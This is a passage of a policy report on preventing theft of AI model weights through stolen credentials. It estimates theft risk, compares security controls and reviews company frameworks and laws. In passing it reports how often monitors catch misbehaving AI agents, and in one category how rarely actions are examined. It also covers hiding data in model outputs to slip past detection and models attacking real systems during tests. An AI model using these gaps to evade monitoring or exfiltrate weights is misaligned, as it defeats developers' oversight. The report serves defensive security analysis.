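Here *r* is the yearly theft rate per account (0.002), *w* is the chance that a stolen credential works (0.067), *A*₁ is the number of accounts that can reach the weights (150), and *A*₂ is the number of other accounts (2,850). As before, *m* is the chance of getting from one of the *A*₂ accounts to the weights, and the last factor is the chance of finishing the copy.

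Intruders make about 0.40 successful logins a year, including 0.02 to accounts that can reach the weights. The copying estimates used 10 percent as the share of other intruders who reach the weights by lateral movement. The comparison below uses 5 percent, so the two routes contribute about equally. About 0.039 intruders a year then reach the weights, and 36 percent of them finish copying the full file in 20 days. That makes 0.014 thefts a year, or a yearly risk of about 1.4 percent.

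| Quantity | Controls for staff accounts | Controls for machine identities |
|---|---|---|
| Theft rate | Company-managed laptops, secret scanning | Keys issued when a job starts, not stored in files |
| Chance that a login works | Hardware keys, sessions bound to one device | Certificates bound to a chip in the server |
| Duration of access | Short sessions, revocation, monitoring | Certificates that expire within hours |
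| Chance of reaching the weights | Least privilege, temporary access, a second approver, interfaces that never release the file | Separate permissions for each job, signed code |
| Chance of finishing the copy | An egress limit on the whole cluster | The same limit |

### Fewer thefts and fewer working logins

On a company-managed laptop, the security team decides which programs may run, so an engineer can't install a doctored game. The login system can also refuse logins from every other device, which keeps company passwords off home computers. Secret-scanning software deals with credentials that programmers expose themselves by checking each code change and rejecting it if it contains a key. On a training cluster, the scanner also has to read notebooks, job settings and logs.

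Programs are safer without stored keys. When the cluster starts a training job, it can issue a certificate that works only for that job, so programmers have no key to paste into a file. Halving the number of thefts halves *E*, whatever the attacker does afterwards.

Device-bound sessions block most attacks that use stolen session tokens, which hardware keys don't stop. The laptop's security chip creates a secret key that never leaves it, and the server regularly checks that the laptop still has the key. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can't pass this check, but malware on the laptop can pass it while the engineer's session is open. A server that runs training jobs can use a security chip in the same way, so a certificate copied from a job fails on any other machine.

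### Shorter access

A training run can last for months, but its certificate can expire every hour if the job renews it automatically. A copied certificate then stops working within an hour. A thief who controls the server where the job runs can keep using each renewed certificate, so the developer has to rebuild the server to get the thief out.

Revocation has a similar gap. Many servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, without contacting the login service, because the cluster has to keep working when that service is down. These servers accept a revoked token until it expires, so shorter token lifetimes reduce the time it remains usable.

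Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, responders had needed more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI built the system to watch its own models, but the same deadlines would suit alerts about an intruder using a stolen login.

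At 100 gigabytes a day, a thief copies about 4 gigabytes in one hour and 23 in five and a half hours, both well below the 125 gigabytes of the example developer's compressed file. For weights, noticing the thief at all therefore matters more than reacting quickly. Speed matters more for keys, since a thief can copy hundreds of them in minutes.

How well regular credential replacement works depends on the egress limit. Suppose the developer removes every intruder once a month, and an interrupted copy has to start again. A thief who needs 1.25 days to copy the compressed file will nearly always finish between two resets. At a limit of 4.2 gigabytes a day, the copy takes 30 days, so almost no thief can finish.

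### Less within reach of one login

Least privilege reduces the number of accounts that can open the weights file, and temporary access reduces how long they can open it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes an early example from 2024, an OpenAI system called AccessManager that gave researchers time-limited permissions. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026), part of the US government's rules for approving cloud services, calls for time-limited access for both people and software.

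Temporary access does not stop a thief who can wait, because someone who holds a researcher's login for 20 days will still have it when the researcher next opens the weights. It mainly slows the copying. If the permission is active for eight hours once a week, a thief copying at 100 gigabytes a day gets about 33 gigabytes a week. The compressed file then takes three weeks to copy instead of 1.25 days, and at *p* = 5 percent the chance of finishing drops from 94 percent to about a third. But if the system grants every request automatically, the thief can ask for more hours, and the developer gains only a record of the request.

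Multiparty authorization prevents this by sending the request to a second person for approval. If nine thieves in ten fail to get that approval, *E* falls tenfold. The attack on LiteLLM showed how the rule can fail, since one break-in yielded both engineers' tokens.

AI agents also make a second reviewer less effective. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both. Sending every agent's request to a person is also unreliable, because people who have to approve hundreds of requests stop reading them.

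A training job can't wait for two people to approve each checkpoint it saves, so the developer can require approval of the code instead. Two people review the code, the system signs it, and the cluster runs only signed code. The job's machine identity can then write new checkpoints and read its own earlier ones, but can't send them elsewhere.

These restrictions depend on nobody tampering with the server that runs the job. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* therefore recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. It also puts the management plane (the systems that start, update and repair servers) in the most sensitive class of network.

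Emergency accounts have to work when the login service is down, so they can't rely on its checks. The developer can split the emergency key between two people, keep both halves offline, alert the whole security team whenever somebody uses the key, and replace it afterwards. It can also limit some emergency accounts to shutting machines down, which makes them far less useful to a thief. Staff may need to stop a cluster within minutes, but they rarely need to read the weights to do it.

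Interfaces go further by letting an account use the weights without being able to read the file. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, run the model inside and accept only a few kinds of request. A thief with an administrator's login could not extract the file, because the device would have no command for doing so. Current confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

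The complete module is probably several years from production. It would not stop someone from querying the model to train an imitation, and it suits finished models better than training jobs, which rewrite the weights constantly.

A developer has to test such controls to find out whether they lower *m*. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises in which testers start with an insider's credentials, which is close to what a credential thief has. They concede that no commercial team can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. The paper discloses that Gekker and several co-authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, but the case for starting from a stolen login doesn't depend on who runs the exercise.

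### A limit on what leaves

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires hardware that caps the data leaving a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the weights. To stay under the cap, a developer can keep data-intensive systems inside the enclave, delete the model's reasoning before sending out an answer, or send only combined results. The standard calls for other controls where the weights are not much larger than the output that has to leave.

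A cap of this kind protects only large files. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a method that checks a model's answers for hidden data. The developer can run the check after every answer while keeping the chance of ever getting a false alarm below a chosen level. The method quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seeds used to generate the answers, but some who knew the seeds remained undetected for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

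At 0.03 bits per token, sending out the compressed weights would take about 33 trillion tokens. A 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, or 250 answers of 35 tokens each. No practical limit on traffic would stop a leak that small, so a developer that encrypts its weights has to keep the key in hardware that never releases it.

### How the ranking changes

The table shows the expected number of thefts per 100 years if the example developer adds one control and changes nothing else. An ordinary thief makes 0.40 successful logins a year and faces a 5 percent daily chance of detection. The patient thief makes 2.0 successful logins a year by looking for accounts without MFA, compresses the file 16-fold, and faces a 0.5 percent daily chance of detection. In all three columns, *m* is 5 percent and 100 gigabytes a day can leave unless the limit changes.

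| Added control | Ordinary thief, full file | Ordinary thief, compressed file | Patient thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 3.7 | 19.4 |
| Half as many credential thefts | 0.7 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| MFA on the 60 exempt accounts | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Hardware keys on the other 2,940 accounts | 0.4 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Second approver who stops nine in ten | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Doubled daily chance of detection | 0.5 | 3.4 | 19.3 |
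| Egress limit ten times tighter | Below 0.001 | 2.1 | 18.3 |

The tighter egress limit is the best control in the first column and among the worst in the last. With this limit, stealing the full file takes too long for an ordinary thief, but the patient thief can still steal the compressed copy in 12.5 days, and defenders have a 6 percent chance of noticing in that time.

For the patient thief, a tenfold improvement in either detection or the egress limit brings the figure down only to about 18, and even a tenfold improvement in both brings it only to 10. A developer that worries about patient thieves therefore needs a much tighter egress limit. At the one-year limit for a compressed copy, 0.34 gigabytes a day, the figure is 3.1.

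Hardware keys cut the risk from ordinary thieves by almost three quarters, but the patient thief avoids them by using the 60 accounts that have no second factor. Requiring MFA on those accounts shows the opposite pattern, and reduces the patient thief's total by 85 percent. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because such a thief would switch to another method. A thief who could get past MFA 24 percent of the time, the rate for targeted attackers against text codes, would still manage about 14 thefts per 100 years. Hardware keys would then help far more than the table indicates.

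Some of these changes are harder to make than others. Enrolling 60 accounts might take a few weeks, while nobody knows how to reliably halve the number of thefts. The 90 percent success rate for the second approver is also invented, and the result depends directly on it. Still, a developer with these numbers should enroll the exempt accounts first, because that is relatively easy and helps against every thief in the table, and then require a second approver.

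### Failures that defeat several controls at once

Multiplying these improvements together is tempting. If a second approver and a separate check on exports each fail one time in ten, a thief should get past both one time in 100. That is correct only if they fail independently. Engineers call a single fault that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. If *c* is the chance of such a fault, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that the two controls fail on their own, the chance that both fail is

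*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

With *c* at 5 percent, the result is about 6 percent instead of 1 percent. Halving *q*₁ would then lower it only to 5.5 percent, so the developer would do better to reduce *c*.

The most likely common cause is the identity provider, the central service that checks logins and confirms users' identities to other systems. An attacker who controls it can log in as any employee, give an account new permissions, and approve a request in a second employee's name. Hardware keys don't help, because the attacker forges the proof of login instead of stealing it, as happened with the stolen signing keys at Microsoft and OpenAI.

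Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that an attacker who wants the weights compromises the example developer's identity provider, and that this attacker always reaches them. This adds 0.36 thefts of the full file per 100 years (0.01 × 0.36 × 100), which is small next to the original 1.4 from the ordinary route. But adding a second approver cuts the ordinary route to 0.14, and most of the remaining risk then comes from the identity provider. The table leaves out this route, so it overstates the benefit of every control that depends on logins.

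An egress limit can survive such a failure if nobody can change it by logging in. An attacker who becomes an administrator can remove a limit set in software, but a hardware cap stays until somebody goes to the building and replaces it. Logs need the same separation, or the intruder can delete the evidence that detection relies on. Thiergart and colleagues apply the principle to encryption by requiring traffic between two sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. OpenAI describes a similar aim for its research network, where compromising one job or supporting service should not be enough to gain access to the internet or another internal network.

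### The SL5 Standard on identity and access

Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, is a supplement to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It contains only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because its task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its main rules on access are these:

- Two people must authorize sensitive actions on protected models or their encryption keys, and for the weights at least one of them must come from the most heavily vetted class of staff.
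- AI chips in a Weight Enclave must prove their identity with a key built into the hardware, and must check each other before exchanging data.
- Only tested and signed code may run in the enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively.
- The network has no outside connections, and two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that give access to it.

The standard's only control under identification and authentication is for AI chips. It sets no MFA rule for staff logins and mentions MFA only for doors. The omission makes some sense because login rules take months rather than years to introduce, and Thiergart and colleagues expect most of them to come from existing government baselines, including FedRAMP's. FedRAMP now calls for passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords with phishing-resistant MFA. It also calls for privileged accounts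 to be disabled or secured after suspicious activity.

The isolated network would change the estimate more than any login rule. A criminal who buys an employee's password can't use it from outside because the network has no outside connection, so *w* is close to zero for that criminal. The remaining routes are people in the building, suppliers' hardware, and data or code that staff bring in.

Version 0.1 gives no figure for the egress cap and does not yet map its rules to the government baselines. It has no measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to steal their own weights, although many of the same defences would apply. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project description from a research training programme, lists the next version of the standard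 and guidance on implementing it among the planned work.

### The cost to research

Much of the burden of these controls falls on researchers. Under the SL5 rules, each new piece of code would need testing and a signature before it could run on the weights, so researchers studying a model's inner workings could not try an idea and adjust it a minute later. The rules also prohibit direct network connections between enclaves at different sites and require transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites may become infeasible as a result.

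There are few measurements of how much work this would take. OpenAI reports that its stricter research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model use being monitored. Both the environments and the monitoring defend against OpenAI's own models as well as thieves, so preventing credential theft accounts for only part of the burden. The SL5 Task Force's plans include a test of how productive researchers are on an isolated network.

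A developer can at least calculate how much a theft would have to cost to justify a control. Suppose waiting for a second approver costs the example developer $5 million a year in lost work. The control prevents about 0.0126 thefts of the full file a year (0.014 − 0.0014), so it pays for itself if a theft would cost more than about $400 million. The threshold is about $150 million for thieves who compress the file and below $30 million for the patient thief. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little, because others would suffer much of the harm if somebody misused the stolen model.

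The money might also do more good elsewhere. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts rated confidential computing and the secure weight module among the ten most important projects for the field, but neither made their list of the ten most cost-effective. Specifications for demanding security tests came second on that list.

### Planning from capability instead of probability

Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker's people, money and skills, and ask which defences could plausibly stop such an operation. They don't estimate how likely any attack is, for good reason. Attackers respond to defences, so a developer can't measure their chance of success once and reuse the figure. The patient thief in the table, for example, would stop targeting the exempt accounts once those accounts required MFA. Top-priority state operations also leave almost no public data, and a developer that waited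 for data would be too late to order the chips and buildings it needed.

The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't rank the controls. If the attacker can use every route, every control looks necessary, and a developer with money for only two has no way to choose which two. The approach also still requires numbers. Under the standard, developers must set the egress cap so that theft is infeasible within an acceptable time, and converting that into gigabytes a day takes the same uncertain judgments about compression and dwell time as the estimates do.

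The estimates also leave out the value of delaying a thief who is never detected, which counts in favour of the capability approach. If defenders have no chance of detecting the thief, *p* is zero and (1 − *p*)^*T* equals 1 however long the copy takes, so the formula gives the egress limit no value. Yet a tight enough limit can delay even an unnoticed thief until the model is obsolete. Against an attacker who may never be noticed, a developer should choose the limit by how long it delays the theft. The probabilities are better suited to deciding what to fix first.

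## What developers' frameworks and laws require

Developers can keep their own risk estimates private, so outsiders have to judge their security from what they publish. The main source is the safety framework, a policy in which a company explains how it will handle severe risks from its models. Twelve companies have published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and laws in Europe and the United States now require frameworks from the largest developers. Some companies also report which controls they already use. These documents don't prove that a control is in place, because a company may not follow through on a promise to use hardware keys, and may not let anyone test its claim that staff use them.

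### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't correspond to RAND's SLs. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 described measures to protect weights against attackers without state backing. These included limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-party authorization and control over the software on staff devices.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy defined the attackers more specifically. According to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ASL-3 covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programs that attack many targets with ordinary methods.

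In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic lists the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover:

- state programs that target the company specifically
- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, which the company defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access.

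The exclusion of insiders matters most for credential theft, because a criminal who steals a researcher's login gains an insider's access. Anthropic aims to stop such criminals but does not claim to stop insiders who have the same access. At the example developer, about half of the intruders who reach the weights use a login stolen from a researcher.

Anthropic gives no assurance that its controls will stop such a thief, but they may, because a second approver can refuse a request no matter who makes it.

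### What Anthropic commits to

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's original 2023 policy required it to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against weight theft, if a model reached a certain capability. The company has since dropped the lists of required controls for each level, which it found too rigid.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models at roughly RAND's SL4, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3.

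Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. This argument applies partly to weight theft, since a thief who finds one company well defended can try another with a similar model. It is much weaker when one company's model is clearly the most capable, because no competitor has equivalent weights to steal.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that the policy retains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one. Anthropic does promise to keep its security measures for weights at least as robust as they are now, but it also decides whether a replacement is as robust as the control it replaces.

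Anthropic sets out its plans for stronger security in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. In the May 2026 version, it aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of major security improvements by July 2027. It had also started research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, but moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026 to free people for the more immediate improvements. After early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks, which the SL5 Standard relies on, would be feasible within one or two years.

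Anthropic also writes in the roadmap that it can maintain the rigour of its protections but cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### Controls Anthropic reports as in place

The February risk report lists ten controls that, according to Anthropic, already protect ASL-3 weights. Together they cover every quantity in the estimate.

| Quantity | Controls Anthropic reports |
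|---|---|
| Theft rate | Staff devices run only approved software |
| Chance that a login works | Hardware keys; logins only from approved company devices; no sensitive operations from outside approved networks |
| Duration of access | New login every hour for privileged cloud accounts; central monitoring with automatic alerts |
| Chance of reaching the weights | Approval by a second employee; separate networks for systems of different sensitivity |
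| Chance of finishing the copy | Limits on outgoing bandwidth; a block on saving weights to outside storage |

The hourly login is the only listed control that specifies a number. Under the earlier model of token theft, if a thief's software tries each token after an hour on average, a stolen token still works 37 percent of the time with one-hour sessions, compared with 92 percent with 12-hour sessions. The network rule should stop many of the remaining attempts, because it is meant to make a stolen token useless from the thief's own machines. Malware on an employee's approved laptop could get around both controls.

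Anthropic gives no figure for the egress bandwidth limit. A developer could truthfully report having such a limit whether it would delay a thief by a day or by a year.

The second risk report, published in August 2026, again lists ten controls. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Anthropic has a good reason to redact the caveats, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but outsiders can't tell whether, for example, every route to the weights requires a second approver.

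An independent reviewer with access to the full text could resolve this without publishing the weaknesses. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. One published outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, covers a different part of the February report. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. According to rud.is, this test found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test did not cover the ten controls on weights.

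Anthropic also says it has tried to align its security program with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used information security standards. Aligning with a general standard is weaker evidence of security than a test in which someone tries to reach the weights with a stolen login.

### Twelve frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies. It scores all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, using practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power as the benchmark. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

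Several criteria concern what the evaluation calls containment, meaning security against theft of the model by outsiders or by the model itself. One is whether a framework sets a measurable threshold for this security, and only two companies scored above zero on it. One of them, Google DeepMind, got 50 percent because it assigns RAND security levels to particular model capabilities.

Even that threshold gives little indication of how often theft would succeed, because RAND's levels, like its feasibility scores, don't account for how often attackers try. Google DeepMind also uses cautious wording, describing stronger security as "recommended" in a passage on models that could help a thief build even more powerful ones.

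A developer can describe its security goal more clearly than the measures for reaching it, or the reverse. Meta scored 75 percent for stating in words how secure a model should be at each level of risk, but only 10 percent for describing the measures that would achieve this. At the highest level, for example, it says only a small number of experts may have access. OpenAI scored 10 percent on the goal, because it declined to state what would count as sufficient, and 40 percent on the measures.

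Meta's framework mentions MFA, but as a defense used by the target of an attack. One of the catastrophic outcomes it is meant to prevent is an AI system that can break into a large company from start to finish, even if the company has patched its software and uses MFA. If a model could do that, its developer would also need to reassess the MFA in its own threat model.

Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework details security measures and requires independent audits for models with High capability, but gives no such detail for those with Critical capability. The framework does require additional safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of unreleased models, praises this rule as an exception among frameworks but finds its details vague or missing.

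The gap became a practical problem in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to work out security for that level, where its framework gave the least guidance.

Amazon scored highest for describing its measures, at 74 percent. Its framework spends almost three pages on them and names specific encryption standards. Amazon also scored highest for evidence that its measures meet their goals, at 50 percent, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of the measures. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 25 percent for outside verification of security, and no other company described a substantive process for it.

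These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company with excellent security and a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also left out risk reports, so Anthropic's list of ten controls did not count toward its score, and they assessed Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. SaferAI, which produced the evaluation, helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, and G42 received the highest score for stating a security goal, 90 percent. The researchers disclose this connection and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether it affected the results.

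### Likelihood, dwell time and detection

Stelling and colleagues found no framework that publishes probabilities for its risk scenarios, and none that defines acceptable risk as a combination of probability and harm. OpenAI comes closest by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say how likely such harm may be before the company has to act.

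Without that figure, a developer has nothing to compare its estimate with. The example developer's risk of losing the full file is about 1.4 percent a year. If one theft in ten led to severe harm, the yearly risk of such harm would be about 0.14 percent. The developer cannot determine from the twelve frameworks whether that is acceptable.

The sections on weight security in Anthropic's February report also give no likelihood of credential theft, no dwell time and no target for detecting an intruder. The report does contain careful measurements of a related problem, how well automatic monitoring catches misbehaviour by the company's own AI coding agents. In one test, the monitor recognised 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. For more than 90 percent of employees, it examined at least a tenth of the agents' code changes and commands.

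The August report also gives figures for other AI traffic inside the company. According to rud.is, one monitor examined 25 percent of the important actions by common coding agents but only 0.2 percent of another category in which models use software tools. At that lower rate, the monitor would have a 50 percent chance of examining at least one of an agent's first 350 or so exchanges.

These figures do not measure the detection of human intruders, and OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts likewise applies to its own models. The figures do suggest that Anthropic could measure how well it detects human intruders by giving testers staff logins and recording how many its security team catches, and how soon.

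For a threat model, how long unauthorized access stays open matters more than how quickly the developer closes it after finding out. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning that contractors had misused an API key to reach Claude Mythos Preview. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks and that the company learned of it from an outside tip.

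### Whether leading developers are at SL3

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also makes the most direct claim about current security, that frontier AI companies are at a level broadly equivalent to RAND's SL3. The only support it cites is RAND's definition of SL3, not an assessment of any company.

Anthropic's reported controls give the claim some support. SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND calls for multiparty authorization and limits on output. The essay classifies Anthropic's rule that staff devices run only approved software as an SL4 measure. It also describes Anthropic's bandwidth limit as progress towards SL4, though RAND calls for hardware enforcement and Anthropic enforces the limit in the network.

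A few advanced controls do not put a developer at one of RAND's security levels, because the benchmarks are cumulative. A company with one SL4 measure may still lack something SL2 requires, and a thief will look for that gap. RAND also intends SL3 to stop insiders, whereas Anthropic excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights from the threats ASL-3 covers, so on that point Anthropic promises less under ASL-3 than SL3 requires.

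Cloud providers are another weak point. The critical LessWrong post argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to protecting against corporate espionage teams. The post concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment, because such a team at a cloud provider could probably get the weights. Confidential computing would weaken this argument if it were ready for AI chips. The post argues from what provider staff could do and gives no example of a theft.

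There is even less evidence for the industry as a whole. xAI's framework scored zero for its security measures because xAI wrote only that it has appropriate standards. xAI may do far more than it publishes, but the framework isn't enough evidence to place it at SL3.

The upper limit is easier to justify. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or nation-states with new attack methods. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, though it knows much less about its competitors' security. SL3 is therefore a plausible guess for the best-documented developer and a generous one for the industry.

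### Security changes in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, followed incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests. It describes a broad effort to harden the company's systems, but most of that work came before the incidents became known in July. In early April, the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.

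Several of the changes help protect against the use of stolen credentials. Fewer people and programs now have standing access to systems that hold weights. Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder on one server to pose as another server. Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, so a thief who takes over a server has to find a permitted route to send the weights out.

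Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts lost their access, but the example developer illustrates the effect of such a cut. If the number of accounts that can reach the weights falls from 150 to 50 and *m* stays at 5 percent, the expected number of thefts of the full file falls from 1.4 to about 0.95 per 100 years. The risk falls by only about a third, even though two thirds of the accounts lose access, because intruders can still start from the other 2,950 accounts and work their way to the weights.

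After July, Anthropic concentrated on tests of its own models. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check the isolation before every test and to keep API keys out of the environment, so that an agent that escapes has fewer credentials to take.

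OpenAI announced its security plans, which include the 30-minute alerts and a more strictly divided research network, a week before Anthropic did. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had already published METR's independent review of its incident. That review examined what the agents had done, so it is not evidence that the new measures work.

Neither company has published measurements from before and after its changes. Outsiders can reasonably lower their risk estimates somewhat, but they have no basis for deciding by how much.

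### What the law requires

| Law | Duty on the security of weights | From | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | January 2026 | State attorney general |
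| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | January 2027 | State authorities |

The EU's Code of Practice is the most specific of these on access. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory should set a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories should give access to the weights only to people and software that need it, enforce this with MFA, and review who has access at least every six months. They should also harden the interfaces to the weights, for instance by limiting the output rate.

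The code lets the company set that limit, and it specifies no maximum dwell time or acceptable chance of theft. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, but the law doesn't prescribe MFA, a second approver or an egress limit. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives developers some reason to stay vague, because a court could recognise a broken promise to use hardware keys for every account much more easily than a broken promise of "appropriate" security.

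Outsiders may also study a different framework from the one that has legal force. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive than the company's compliance framework.

The EU code and SB 53 also differ on which thefts a developer must report and how quickly. The EU code gives developers five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights. SB 53 normally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights or unauthorized access to them counts as one only if it results in death or injury. California might therefore have no record of a theft that the developer knew about but that hurt nobody.
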